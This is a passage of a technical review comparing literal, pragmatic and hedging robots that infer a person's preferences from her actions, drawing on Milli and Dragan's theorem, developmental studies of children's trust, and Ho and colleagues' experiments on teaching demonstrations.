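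The mismatch at the bottom of the theorem's order, a literal human with a pragmatic robot, also occurs in current systems. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), language models followed instructions that left some details unstated. When the speaker relied on context to supply those details, GPT chose the reading that context suggested 98% of the time, Claude 92.4% and Gemini 88.8%. When the speaker was literal, that reading was often wrong. Even when feedback suggested that it probably was, GPT still chose it 79% of the time, Claude 92.4% and Gemini 70%. These figures don't measure how serious the mistakes were, but they suggest that a system can be pragmatic by default even if nobody decided that it should be.

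### When the robot is not a best response

Steps 1 and 3 require each robot to make the best possible use of its own human's behaviour. Bayes' rule achieves this only if the robot has the right model of the human and the right prior over reward functions, and can do the calculation exactly.

A pragmatic robot has a harder calculation because it must first work out what a literal robot would infer. *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications* (2022) compared exact and approximate listeners that infer which program a speaker has in mind. With an idealised pragmatic speaker, all the literal listeners did well, as expected from step 2. Among the pragmatic listeners, a neural network did worse than the exact calculation. The suggested explanation is that its small errors accumulated as it multiplied probabilities together and reasoned about the speaker. If such errors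 are large enough, step 1 fails, and the literal robot can be the better choice even with a teacher.

In the same experiments, a simplified literal listener did better than the exact literal one when people wrote the specifications. The exact listener was the best response to a mathematical model of a speaker, but evidently not to those people. Milli and Dragan found a similar problem in their experiment, where the pragmatic robot had no advantage even with people who were trying to teach. They argue that a model that predicts people better may not help.

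Step 3 can also fail, and then the pragmatic robot may do better with both kinds of human. In Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' simulations of robot arms, with 100 demonstrations per goal, the pragmatic learner guessed goals more accurately than the literal one even with the naive teacher. The accuracy of the two mismatched pairs also ranked in the opposite order from the theorem's. These results don't contradict the theorem, because neither learner had a model of the teacher, so the literal learner wasn't a best response to the naive teacher.

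### When teaching does not improve on literal behaviour

The usual formula for a teacher doesn't guarantee step 2, even though that step looks the safest of the three because it requires only that teaching do no harm.

The evidence comes from the Rational Speech Act framework, a family of models in which speakers and listeners reason about each other. Its speaker follows the same formula as the teacher of Ho and colleagues, with the same exponent α and an adjustment if some utterances cost more effort. Many researchers had assumed that each further round of reasoning makes communication better. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that it may not. What never falls from round to round is

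(randomness of the speaker's choices) + α × (expected utility),

where they measure the randomness by its entropy. The listener's update affects only the utility, so it can't make the utility worse. The speaker's update can give up utility in exchange for more random choices. In an example with three meanings and three utterances, utility rose with further rounds at α = 1.2 and fell at α = 0.9.

Zaslavsky and colleagues also show that the utility can't fall if the speaker starts out choosing as randomly as the meanings of the words allow. The literal owner in the garden meets this condition because she is equally likely to choose grass or pavement whenever both are allowed.

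A simple change to the garden makes step 2 fail. Suppose a literal owner who allows grass enjoys walking on it and does so nine times in ten, with no thought of the robot. Her ordinary behaviour is already very informative, and the literal robot's expected log loss is 0.168. If she instead teaches according to the formula with α = 0.5, she takes the pavement 23% of the time rather than 10%, because a teacher with such a low α chooses more randomly than someone who simply likes grass. The literal robot's loss rises to 0.325. A pragmatic robot that expects this kind of teaching has a loss of only 0.188 with the literal owner. The order of the two mismatches is therefore reversed, and taking a teacher literally is now worse than mistaking a literal owner for a teacher.

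Teaching can also fail to help a literal robot because it was meant for one that infers more. People often leave out what they expect a listener to work out. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) paired artificial speakers and listeners with the same or different levels of pragmatic reasoning, in a simple setting with a small vocabulary. Learners did better with explicit, literal language whatever their own level. To learn from pragmatic speakers, they needed to reason about the speaker and the context. If the payoff is how well the listener understands, leaving words out in this way isn't an improving response to a literal listener.

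### Levels more than one apart

The theorem covers only neighbouring levels. If the human may be at level 0 or level 2, each robot is still the best one for its own human, but the middle step of the argument is missing. The level 2 human is defined as doing well with the level 1 robot, and that doesn't determine how well she does with the literal robot.

A small example shows that the order can reverse. A person wants a window either open or closed, with equal probability. She can say which or stay silent, and the robot has to guess what she wants.

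- At level 0, she says "open" half the time if she wants it open, and "closed" 60% of the time if she wants it closed. Otherwise she is silent. The literal robot therefore takes silence to mean "open" and is right 80% of the time.
- At level 1, she always speaks up if she wants the window open, and says "closed" 70% of the time if she wants it closed. The literal robot is now right 85% of the time. The level 1 robot takes silence to mean "closed" and is always right.
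- At level 2, she has noticed that silence works and no longer says "closed" at all. The level 1 robot is still always right. So is the level 2 robot, which reads silence in the same way.

With the level 2 human, the literal robot opens the window every time she wants it closed, so it is right only 50% of the time. The level 2 robot is right 75% of the time with the level 0 human. The literal robot now does worse when mismatched, and its worst case is also worse. It fails because the level 2 human relies on a convention that appears only after level 0, which the literal robot has not learned.

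### When the payoffs are not shared

The proof assumes that the human and the robot share a single payoff. If the human has aims of her own, steps 1 and 3 still hold, because they concern only how well each robot does by the designer's measure, but step 2 can fail, because she may improve her own payoff by misleading the robot.

Suppose an owner is happy to walk on her grass but always takes the pavement because she doesn't want a delivery company's robot to find out. A literal robot treats each walk as weak evidence that grass is forbidden, and its expected log loss is 0.752. A robot that expected concealment would ignore her walks and have an expected log loss of 0.693 with any owner, so wrongly assuming that an owner is literal leads to a higher loss here than wrongly assuming that she is concealing her preferences.

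Smaller differences in aims are probably more common. In the model Milli and Dragan used for their experiment, the human weighs her own points against the robot's learning, while the robot is scored only on how accurate its guess is. Her behaviour may well make the robot more accurate, but her aims alone don't guarantee it.

### A reply from the pragmatic side

In a direct reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac accept that pragmatic robots may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about the human. But they argue that even when the assumption is wrong, a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does and so gives her more control over the result.

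Lazarski and Fernández Fisac illustrate this with a building game. A human and a robot have stacked one block on another and have two left to place. The human places the next block, and the robot places the last. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct placement earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point. A literal human who wants the tall shape is equally likely to place her block at the side or on top.

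Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/4 that the human wants the wide shape. If she places her block at the side, the literal robot raises that probability only to 2/5, so it puts the next block on top and finishes the tall shape. If she places her block on top, the robot puts the next one at the side and again finishes the tall shape. Whenever the starting probability is below 1/3, she cannot get the wide shape, however rational the robot takes her to be. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, at least in the short run. The pragmatic robot takes a block at the side to mean "wide" and a block on top to mean "tall", whatever its starting probability, so she can always get the shape she wants.

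This doesn't refute the theorem, as the paper's own payoffs show when a literal human plays the game. If a quarter of people want the wide shape, as the robot believes, the literal robot averages 1.5 points with either kind of human. The pragmatic robot averages 2 with a pedagogic human but only 1.25 with a literal one, so it outscores the literal robot only if the probability that the human is pedagogic is above 1/3.

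The literal robot gives the wrong shape to the 25% of people who want the wide one, and they can't prevent it. When humans are literal, the pragmatic robot gives the wrong shape to 37.5% of them, all of whom wanted the tall shape and happened to start at the side. They could have avoided this by starting on top, if they had known. Whether the pragmatic robot is an improvement depends on whether people discover how it interprets them, which the theorem doesn't address because it treats the human's behaviour as fixed.

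The reply is stronger when the robot's prior is wrong. Suppose the robot still gives the wide shape a starting probability of 1/4, but half of all people want it. With literal humans, the literal robot averages 1 point and the pragmatic robot 1.5. The pragmatic robot does better even though it is wrong about how these people choose their actions, because its response depends on what they do and not on its mistaken prior. The theorem's third step fails here because a robot with the wrong prior isn't a best response. In this game, the pragmatic robot outscores the literal one with literal humans whenever more than a third of them want the wide shape and the robot's starting probability for that shape is below a third.

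The pragmatic robot's confidence also depends on the human having enough reason to teach. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's model, the pedagogic human imagines a literal robot that sometimes errs, and she chooses the placement that works best with it. If that robot errs often (β = 1) and starts at 1/4, the informative placement is worth at least half a point more to her than the other. If it rarely errs (β = 5) and starts at 1/100, the difference is less than a thousandth of a point. Unless she is almost perfectly rational, she would then choose nearly at random, and a robot that took her choice as a clear signal would often be wrong.

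Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's main theorem also covers only games where every goal has its own action that reveals it, and where the human gives up nothing by choosing that action. In these games, one round of reasoning produces the best possible pair of human and robot. The paperclip game isn't one of them, because the human gives up some of her own output to teach. They leave for later work the games where one action is best for several goals and so only narrows down what the human wants.

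## The case for leaving the human's depth uncertain

The literal robot and the pragmatic robot both decide whether a person is teaching before they see her do anything. A third kind of robot hedges over depth instead. It starts with a probability for each depth, updates those probabilities along with its beliefs about the reward, and acts on the combination.

### One update for two unknowns

Suppose the robot has a prior P(r) over reward functions and a prior P(k) over depths, where k is 0 for a literal human and 1 for a pedagogic one. After it sees her take action a, Bayes' rule gives

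P(r, k | a) ∝ P(a | r, k) · P(r) · P(k)

P(a | r, k) is the probability that a person at depth k who wants r would do a. To decide how to help her, the robot needs to know what she wants and not why she acted as she did, so it adds up the probabilities over depth:

P(r | a) = Σₖ P(r, k | a)

The robot then picks the action with the highest expected reward under these beliefs. If it will see more of her behaviour, it also keeps the joint probabilities, because her depth affects how it should interpret what she does next. The literal robot is the special case where P(k = 0) = 1, and the pragmatic robot is the case where P(k = 1) = 1.

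Multiplying P(r) by P(k) assumes that what the human wants has no bearing on whether she teaches, which can be false. In the paperclip game, only people with nearly even preferences had a reason to depart from their own best output. A robot can allow for this by starting from a joint prior P(r, k), but someone has to specify that prior.

### Equal odds in the garden

Suppose the robot thinks the owner is equally likely to be literal or pedagogic, and that the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, so each of the four combinations starts at 1/4. The owner then takes the pavement. The robot multiplies each starting probability by the chance that such an owner would do so, which is 1/2 for a literal owner who allows grass, 1/10 for a pedagogic owner who allows it, and 1 for either kind of owner who forbids it. After rescaling, its beliefs are as follows.

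| After a walk on the pavement | Literal owner | Pedagogic owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass allowed | 5/26 | 1/26 | 3/13 |
| Grass forbidden | 10/26 | 10/26 | 10/13 |
| Total | 15/26 | 11/26 | 1 |

The belief in "allowed" is 3/13, or 0.23, which lies between the literal robot's 1/3 and the pragmatic robot's 1/11. It is slightly above the midpoint because literal owners take the pavement more often, which makes the walk weak evidence that the owner is literal.

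With a literal owner, the expected log loss is

1/4 × ln(13/3) + 1/2 × ln(13/10) = 0.498.

With a pedagogic owner, the 1/4 becomes 1/20 and the loss is 0.204.

| Robot | Loss with a literal owner | Loss with a pedagogic owner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.477 | 0.258 | 0.368 |
| Hedging | 0.498 | 0.204 | 0.351 |
| Pragmatic | 0.647 | 0.168 | 0.407 |

The hedging robot ranks second with each kind of owner but first on average. It must rank first on average if its odds are right, because it is the best response to a population in which half the owners are pedagogic. The odds don't need to be exact, since a robot that starts with a 50% chance that its owner is pedagogic has a lower average loss than either fixed robot whenever between 28% and 80% of owners are.

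Hedging doesn't overturn Milli and Dragan's worst-case argument. But compared with the literal robot, the hedging robot loses only 0.02 nats with a literal owner and gains 0.05 nats with a pedagogic one.

When the human may be at level 0 or level 2, hedging can also improve the worst case. In the window example, a robot that considers those two levels equally likely takes silence to mean "closed", as the level 2 robot does. It is right at least 75% of the time with either human, while the literal robot's worst case is 50%.

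Hedging can change whether a robot takes the shortcut across the lawn. After a walk on the pavement, if the penalty for forbidden grass, c, is between 1 and 5 points, the fixed literal robot takes the shortcut and the fixed pragmatic robot refuses. At equal odds, the hedging robot takes it if c is below 3 and refuses if c is above 3. Each choice is the better one on average.

Hedging still leaves the robot with errors after repeated walks. After three walks on the pavement, the hedging robot's belief in "allowed" is about 1/17, roughly half the correct figure if the owner is literal. If the owner is pedagogic, the robot still has about half of the literal robot's needless doubt.

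If a hedging robot's models of each depth and its prior over rewards are right, its expected log loss about the reward exceeds the matched robot's by at most −ln of the prior probability it gave to the true depth. With two depths at equal odds, this limit is 0.693 nats, however many actions the robot watches. A pragmatic robot's loss has no such limit. With the figures in Milli and Dragan's original example, its log loss is infinite if a literal owner who allows grass takes the pavement even once.

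This guarantee depends on the model of each depth being accurate. If real teachers behave like neither model, spreading probability over both may not help. Milli and Dragan found no gain from blending the two models when real people gave the demonstrations.

### When reward and depth explain the same act

The robot learns from a walk on the grass that grass is allowed, but it learns little about why the owner walked there. Pedagogic owners walk on grass in 45% of gardens and literal owners in 25%, so the probability that she is pedagogic rises only from 0.50 to 0.64. After a walk on the pavement, it falls to 0.42. If she forbids grass, the robot can't learn her depth from any number of walks, because both kinds of owner then always take the pavement.

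The problem gets worse if the owner might like walking on grass. A literal owner who enjoys her lawn takes each path with exactly the same probability as a pedagogic owner who has no preference, so the robot can never tell the two apart by watching them cross. This matters when the robot later plans a route, because it should take the first owner over the lawn, while the second doesn't care which way she goes.

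Repeated walks help the robot infer the owner's depth only if she keeps teaching a lesson it has already learned. In that case, once the robot knows that grass is allowed, each further walk on the grass multiplies the odds of "pedagogic" by 1.8, and a walk on the pavement divides them by 5. Five walks on the grass in a row would raise the probability from 0.50 to about 0.95. In Milli and Dragan's model, however, one walk on the grass leaves no further teaching bonus to earn, so she goes back to choosing as a literal owner would, and her walks don't reveal her depth until she has something new to teach.

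Suppose instead that she has many gardens, each with its own rule. If the robot knows none of the rules, it needs to watch her cross more than thirty gardens, on average, to become about 95% sure of her depth. If it already knows that grass is allowed in all of them, and she doesn't realise that it knows, six to eight are enough. Each walk is much more informative about her depth when the rewards are known, because the robot no longer has to infer the garden's rule from the same walk.

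Acts that the human would normally avoid can help the robot tell the explanations apart even faster. Suppose the grass is wet, so a literal owner who allows walking on it does so only one time in twenty. A teacher who follows the formula of Ho and colleagues with α = 2, and doesn't mind wet shoes, still walks there about 81% of the time. One walk on wet grass then raises the probability of "pedagogic" from 0.50 to 0.94. The size of the increase depends on how erratic the robot thinks people are. If it expects a literal owner to walk on wet grass a quarter of the time, the same walk raises the probability only to 0.77.

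Ho and colleagues built a costly signal of this kind into a grid game in their work on communicative demonstrations. Strong green squares carried a player forward two squares three times in four, and weak ones did so one time in four. Otherwise she moved one square. Landing on a red square lost her 10 points, so trying to jump over one lost 2.5 points on average if the green squares were strong and 7.5 if they were weak. A player who tries it when a safe route is nearly as short shows that she expects the jump to work, even if it fails. The observer learns this only if he thinks about what she was attempting. If he only counts how far each jump carried her, a safe jump teaches him just as much, and a teacher who expected such an observer would have no reason to take the risk.

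### Judging the speaker along with the message

Developmental psychologists have studied a closely related problem. Eaves and Shafto (2012), in *Unifying pedagogical reasoning and epistemic trust*, contrast research on how children benefit from people who want to teach them with research on how they guard against people who may be wrong or dishonest. A child who hears a new word has to decide what it means and whether to believe the speaker, often from the same utterance.

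Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, model this as a single inference. Let s be the correct label for an object, n whether the speaker knows it, h whether she wants to help, and ℓ the label she gives. The child's beliefs are then

P(s, n, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, n, h) · P(s) · P(n) · P(h).

A knowledgeable speaker believes the correct label, while an ignorant one believes a label picked at random. A helpful speaker tends to choose the label most likely to make the child share her belief, and an unhelpful one avoids it. The child uses the label she hears to infer which label is correct, whether the speaker is knowledgeable, and whether the speaker is helpful, just as the hedging robot infers both reward and depth.

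If the child already knows that the object is a ball, hearing the label lets her learn only about the speaker. With four possible labels, a speaker who guesses is right a quarter of the time, so three correct names in a row are 64 times as likely from a speaker who reliably says what she knows as from one who guesses. The robot can learn about the human in the same way, using gardens whose rules it already knows.

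Shafto and colleagues compared the model with four earlier experiments on four-year-olds and found a correlation of 0.82 between its predictions and the children's choices. The model fit best with a prior probability of 0.6 that a speaker was helpful and 0.6 that a speaker was knowledgeable, with stronger priors where children had good reason for them. Models that included only knowledge or only intent couldn't account for the results.

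In one experiment, a puppet looked under two cups and pointed to the one that supposedly hid a sweet. At first, all the four-year-olds chose the cup it pointed to. After the experimenter warned them that the puppet always lied, about 77% chose the other cup. Three-year-olds went on trusting it. The model reproduces this if three-year-olds start with a prior of 0.9 that people are helpful and hold it more firmly. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation, that three-year-olds may not understand the word "liar". If the model's explanation is right, the experiment shows the risk of an overconfident prior in a joint inference. A learner with such a prior considers both possibilities but hardly responds to evidence for the one it thinks less likely.

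Older learners seem to use more kinds of evidence. *Developmental Shifts in the Use of Accuracy and Calibration* (2026) reports that adults considered both how often a speaker had been right and whether her confidence matched her knowledge. Four-year-olds used only her accuracy, and three-year-olds showed limited signs of tracking accuracy at all.

The psychological model doesn't fully solve the robot's problem, because every speaker in it chooses her words for their effect on the child. A helpful speaker wants the child to share her belief, and an unhelpful one wants to prevent it. The model leaves out the literal owner, who crosses her garden without thinking about the robot. A robot that had to deal with teachers, deceivers and people who aren't thinking about it would need to consider all three.

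### Recognising an act of communication

Ho and colleagues come closer to the robot's problem by modelling "mixed-order observers", who are unsure whether to interpret an action literally or pragmatically. Such an observer might wonder both where someone thinks the cookies are and whether she is trying to show him. A simulated observer of this kind, tested on demonstrations by real people, assigned a higher probability of teaching to those who had been told to teach. The demonstrator can also make the inference easier by signalling that she intends to communicate.

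Inefficient movement may be a clue that someone is trying to communicate, but inefficiency alone is a poor test. *Communicating through Acting* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment by Royka and colleagues in which observers were more likely to see repeated movements as communication if no practical goal easily explained them. For their own experiment, Gong, Jiang and colleagues filmed an actress making 30 everyday movements, such as drinking from a mug. She made the same movements with the object in her hand, on the table within her reach, and absent. Thirty students rated how communicative each one-second clip was, from 1 to 7, and described what she was doing.

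| Object | Average rating | Correctly identified the action |
|---|---|---|
| In her hand | 4.23 | 98% |
| On the table | 5.29 | 85% |
| Absent | 3.87 | 42% |

The clips without an object scored lowest, though they should have scored highest if people simply looked for actions with no practical explanation. The movements looked most communicative when viewers could recognise the actress's goal but could also see that she wasn't achieving it. Gong and colleagues conclude that people jointly infer the practical goal and the intention to communicate. The actress faced the viewer, and participants decided for themselves what "communicative" meant, so the ratings may not carry over to a robot watching someone from across a room. They do suggest that a robot shouldn't treat an inefficient action as a lesson unless it also has a plausible account of what the lesson is.

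People often remove the doubt by saying that they are about to show something. In an experiment by Butler and Markman (2012), which Ho and colleagues later modelled, an adult was tidying up when a wooden block landed on some paperclips and picked them up like a magnet. With some children, he appeared to drop the block and said "Oops!" With others, he placed it there deliberately without addressing them, and with a third group he first said "Look, watch this". The children then played with similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds who had heard the announcement explored the blocks longer and tried more often to pick up paperclips with them. Four-year-olds in the other two groups behaved much alike, and three-year-olds didn't show the pattern.

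Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to how the children interpreted the action. If the adult is only tidying up, putting the block on the paperclips is an unexplained slip, though the result is still some evidence of magnetism. If he is demonstrating, the action makes sense as a way to show that such blocks are magnetic, so the children have a stronger reason to conclude that they are.

An announcement can also weaken an inference. Király and colleagues (2013) had infants watch an adult switch on a light with her forehead while her hands were either free or holding a blanket around her. When she first called the infant's name and made eye contact, infants copied the forehead movement more if her hands were free. Without those cues, there was no detectable difference. In the model of Ho and colleagues, a teacher who uses her head when her hands are free is showing that the head matters.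 If her hands are full, she is showing only that the light is worth switching on, so a pragmatic observer is less inclined than a literal one to switch it on with his head.

These experiments show that children can interpret the same action differently depending on an explicit cue, but not that they can work out the demonstrator's reasoning depth from the action alone, because the models assume a literal observer when the cue is absent and a pragmatic one when it is present.

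### When a teacher leaves something out

Even a learner who correctly recognises teaching can infer too much from it. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) showed 85 preschool children a toy that could do several things. According to Glessmer (2015) in *Can there be “too much” instruction?*, the experimenter told one group she would show them how the toy worked, demonstrated a single function, and then said, "This is how my toy works!" Other children saw an interrupted lesson, an adult who didn't seem to know the toy, or no demonstration.

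Children who had the full lesson concentrated on the function they had seen and explored the toy less than the others. This was reasonable, because a teacher who knew of other functions would presumably have shown them. The robot in the garden reasons the same way when it sees a pedagogic owner take the pavement. An interrupted lesson doesn't support the conclusion that the toy has no other functions, because the teacher may not have finished. The children who had the full lesson were right that the adult was teaching but wrong to assume that she had taught them everything, and this assumption kept them from discovering what else the toy did.

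Children can correct for this when they find out that a teacher has left something out. In *Sins of omission*, Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014) found that six- and seven-year-olds rated a teacher lower if the toy she had demonstrated had other functions she hadn't shown. When such a teacher then demonstrated a new toy, children explored it more widely than they did after the same demonstration by a teacher who had been thorough with the first toy.

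A hedging robot would make a similar correction. Suppose it sees an owner take the pavement and later learns from someone else that grass was allowed. A literal owner who allows grass is five times as likely as a pedagogic one to take the pavement, so the probability that she is pedagogic falls from 1/2 to 1/6. If she takes the pavement in another garden, the robot's belief that grass is allowed there will be 13/43, or 0.30, instead of 0.23, which is close to what a literal robot would believe. This correction depends on someone else telling the robot the first garden's rule. Otherwise it has only her walks to go on, and those can take more than thirty gardens to show whether she is teaching.

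## Whether people teach the way the models say

The theorem that favours the literal robot is about idealised agents. Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on demonstrations by real people, which Ho and colleagues had collected for *Showing versus Doing*, the 2016 paper that supplied the formula for a teacher. The pragmatic robot had no advantage, even when the people were teaching. But when Ho, Littman and colleagues showed the same demonstrations to human observers in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (2018), those who had been told that the demonstrator was teaching did slightly better.

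### Doing a task and showing it

Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online for each of two experiments. In the simpler one, players moved around a grid with three possible goals. The doing group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the showing group earned one for how well a partner did after watching them. Reaching a goal already reveals which one it is, so the route hardly mattered. The showing group still took the more revealing route to two of the goals more often, on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. For the remaining goal, the model predicted no difference, but the showing group swerved more often, on an average of 0.83 trials compared with 0.26. Ho and colleagues suggest that people swerved to signal that they were now heading directly for the goal.

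The later papers reanalysed the other experiment, which used a grid of coloured tiles. Reaching the yellow goal earned 10 points, and white tiles earned nothing. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Each point was worth two cents.

Every participant first practised on all eight reward functions, finding out which colours were dangerous by stepping on them and then using that knowledge on a new grid. They had therefore all faced the learner's problem. In the main rounds, the experimenters told everyone which colours were safe. The doing group played only for points. The showing group played for points too, but they also heard that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their own bonus. The experimenters gave the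 showing group no feedback and paid them as if their partners had done as well as possible, so they never found out whether their teaching had worked.

After excluding two participants with missing data, Ho and colleagues had 29 people in each group and 464 demonstrations, one from each person for each reward function. The doing group mostly took efficient routes. The showing group crossed more kinds of safe tile, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth between safe colours. The table gives the averages.

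| | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The returns stand out most and may have helped observers notice the teaching. People tend to see repetition with no outside goal as communication, as Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*.

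The two groups earned about the same number of points (p = 0.80). Detours took time but didn't lower a player's score, since safe tiles were worth as much as white ones and extra steps carried no penalty. The experiment therefore shows that people teach when it doesn't reduce their score. It didn't test how much they would give up to teach.

In the game with strong and weak green squares from *Communication in Action*, players lost a point for each step and 10 for landing on a red square. The showing group also won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell which kind of green square they had. Ho and colleagues found that the showing group made 0.71 more jumps per round than the doing group, and the odds that a jump risked landing on red were about 2.7 times as high. So people accepted a likely loss in order to teach, at least when the lesson was worth much more than the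 loss.

### How well the teaching model fits

In the 2016 paper, Ho and colleagues compared two models of their participants. The literal model was a Boltzmann chooser, and the pedagogic model applied their formula for a teacher to a list of possible paths. The literal model fitted the doing group better, and the pedagogic model fitted the showing group better. The showing group weren't just being careless, because the pedagogic model fitted them better even when the literal model's randomness was adjusted to match their behavior.

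That pedagogic model chose whole paths from a finite list, which made long or repetitive demonstrations hard to handle, and some participants took more than 25 steps. In the 2018 paper, Ho and colleagues replaced it with the model that Milli and Dragan later used, in which the teacher plans one step at a time and receives for each step

r′ = r + κ(b₁ − b₀)

where r is the ordinary reward, b₀ and b₁ are the literal observer's belief in the true reward function before and after the step, and κ sets how much she cares about teaching. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the bonuses for a whole demonstration add up to κ times the total rise in belief. The observer begins at 1/8, so the total can't exceed 7/8 of κ however long she keeps going. A loop is worth making only if it leaves the observer more certain.

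Ho and colleagues tested this model against a version in which her actions give the observer no information, so she has no reason to teach. They rejected the version without teaching for seven of the eight reward functions in the showing group, but for only one in the doing group.

In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues then fitted the models to each participant separately. Allowing for teaching added three adjustable parameters, which would raise the test statistic by about 3 on average even for someone who never taught. The statistic averaged 3.47 in the doing group, about what chance would produce, and 13.50 in the showing group. The showing group's standard deviation was 8.78, so the teaching model fitted some people far better than others.

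In the game with green squares, however, the teaching model fitted both groups significantly better than the literal model, with averages of about 4.5 for the doing group and 32 for the showing group. The doing group's small departure from the literal model may have occurred because people taught a little without being asked to, or just because they behaved in unusual ways that the more flexible teaching model could fit.

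These tests show that people who have a reason to teach depart from literal behaviour in roughly the direction the model predicts. That isn't enough for a robot, which has to infer what a person wanted from what she did. A model can describe people's behaviour better than the alternative and still mislead the robot.

### Both robots on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan gave the demonstrations on coloured tiles to a literal robot and a pragmatic one. Each robot started with all eight reward functions equally probable, updated the probabilities after every step, and finally guessed the most probable one. A guess counted as correct only if it was right about all three colours, so random guessing would succeed one time in eight.

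The pragmatic robot did significantly worse with the doing group than the literal robot did with the showing group, as the theorem predicts. This result compares different people as well as different robots, as does the theorem's ranking of the two mismatches, and the showing group gave better demonstrations.

The pragmatic robot was less accurate than the literal one with both groups. The theorem predicts this for the doing group, but with the showing group the pragmatic robot should have been more accurate. The difference in the showing group was not significant.

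Milli and Dragan conclude that the robot should be literal whether or not the human is teaching. That conclusion is too strong for people who are teaching, because the difference between the robots was not statistically significant there. The pragmatic robot was designed for people who teach, but it had no detectable advantage with them in the experiment.

When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated people who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic robot beat the literal one. Its advantage disappeared only with real teachers, so the cause had to be some difference between them and the model, not an error in the robots' calculations.

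### Teachers who sometimes act literally

Milli and Dragan proposed that the showing group fell somewhere between the literal and pedagogic models. The theorem gives a reason to expect this to reduce the pragmatic robot's performance more than the literal robot's. Of the four pairings, the pragmatic robot does best with a pedagogic human and worst with a literal one. The literal robot's results lie between these, so the pragmatic robot's performance drops further if a supposed teacher turns out to be literal.

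The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the doing group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the showing group. The other 30% may have ignored the request to teach, or taught in a way the model doesn't capture. Some of them were probably misclassified, since about one in ten of the doing group were classified as teaching. If the method misclassifies real teachers equally often, only about a quarter of the showing group were acting literally.

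When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% of people followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, about ten percentage points lower than when everyone followed the pedagogic model. The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. If the pragmatic robot was nearly always right about the people who followed the pedagogic model, it must have been right about only two in three of those who followed the literal one.

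They also tried letting each person switch between teaching and literal behaviour from step to step. The probability of action a is then

P(a) = α · P(a | pedagogic) + (1 − α) · P(a | literal)

where α is the share of steps that follow the pedagogic model. For the showing group as a whole, the best value was α = 0.5. It is tempting to read this as people teaching half the time, but even α = 0.01 and α = 0.99 predicted the demonstrations far better than either model did alone. A likely reason is that each pure model considers some of the steps people took almost impossible. If the literal model gives a step a one-in-a-billion chance and the pedagogic model gives it one in five, a 1% share of the pedagogic model raises its probability to about one in 500. Much of the improvement could therefore come from a few surprising steps.

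Individuals also differed widely, and their best-fitting values of α formed two loose clusters instead of gathering around 0.5. This variation affected the pragmatic robot's accuracy more than the average did. The robot was right 97% of the time when every simulated person had α = 0.5, but only 90% of the time when each had the value estimated for a real participant. It can still learn plenty from someone who teaches at half her steps, but with someone who hardly teaches at all, it draws conclusions from choices that weren't meant to teach it anything.

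Variation between people therefore explains only part of the problem. Milli and Dragan note that even at 90%, the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one, but with the real showing group it was slightly behind. Some other difference between the people and the model must have eliminated the rest of its lead while affecting the literal robot less. They don't know what that difference was, and they consider this the best reason to choose the literal robot. A designer who allows for people teaching only some of the time still can't prepare for departures that nobody has identified.

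The mixtures could detect people who taught less than the model expects, but couldn't represent people who taught differently. The swerving in the simpler experiment was probably a different way of teaching, since the showing group swerved more often and had no reason to under the model. Participants also believed their audience was another person. They may have expected that person to recognise a lesson, as a pragmatic observer would, whereas in the model they teach an observer who takes every action literally.

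### Human observers of the same demonstrations

For the 2018 paper, Ho and colleagues showed all 464 demonstrations to new participants. Each person watched one demonstration and judged whether each of the three colours was safe or dangerous, with a small bonus at stake. Half the participants first read that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. The other half did not read this. Two people judged each demonstration under each instruction, for a total of 1,856 observers.

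*Communication in Action* reports the same results in more detail. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high for demonstrations from the showing group as for those from the doing group. Telling observers that the demonstrator was teaching had a smaller but also significant effect, multiplying the odds by only 1.14. If observers would otherwise have been right 80% of the time, the instruction would raise that to about 82%, and a demonstration from the showing group to about 86%.

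If a pragmatic reading helps only with teachers, the instruction should have improved judgements of the showing group and worsened those of the doing group. Ho and colleagues found no significant interaction of this kind (p = 0.52). Their estimates imply that the instruction raised the odds of a correct judgement by about 19% for the showing group and 9% for the doing group. The difference is small and in the expected direction, but the margin of error is wide enough that the instruction could have slightly worsened judgements of the doing group.

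Observers also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Their ratings were 3.3 points higher for demonstrations from the showing group and 3.6 points higher when they were told that the demonstrator was teaching. Being told this raised confidence about as much as better demonstrations did, but improved accuracy much less. The pragmatic robot in the garden was similarly overconfident with literal owners.

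The instruction didn't help in every task. In the game with green squares, 320 people watched recordings of the players and judged whether the squares were strong or weak. Recordings from the showing group more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, but the instruction made no difference (p = 0.90). Ho and colleagues suggest that interpretation mattered less here because observers chose between two possibilities instead of eight.

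### Why the two analyses differ

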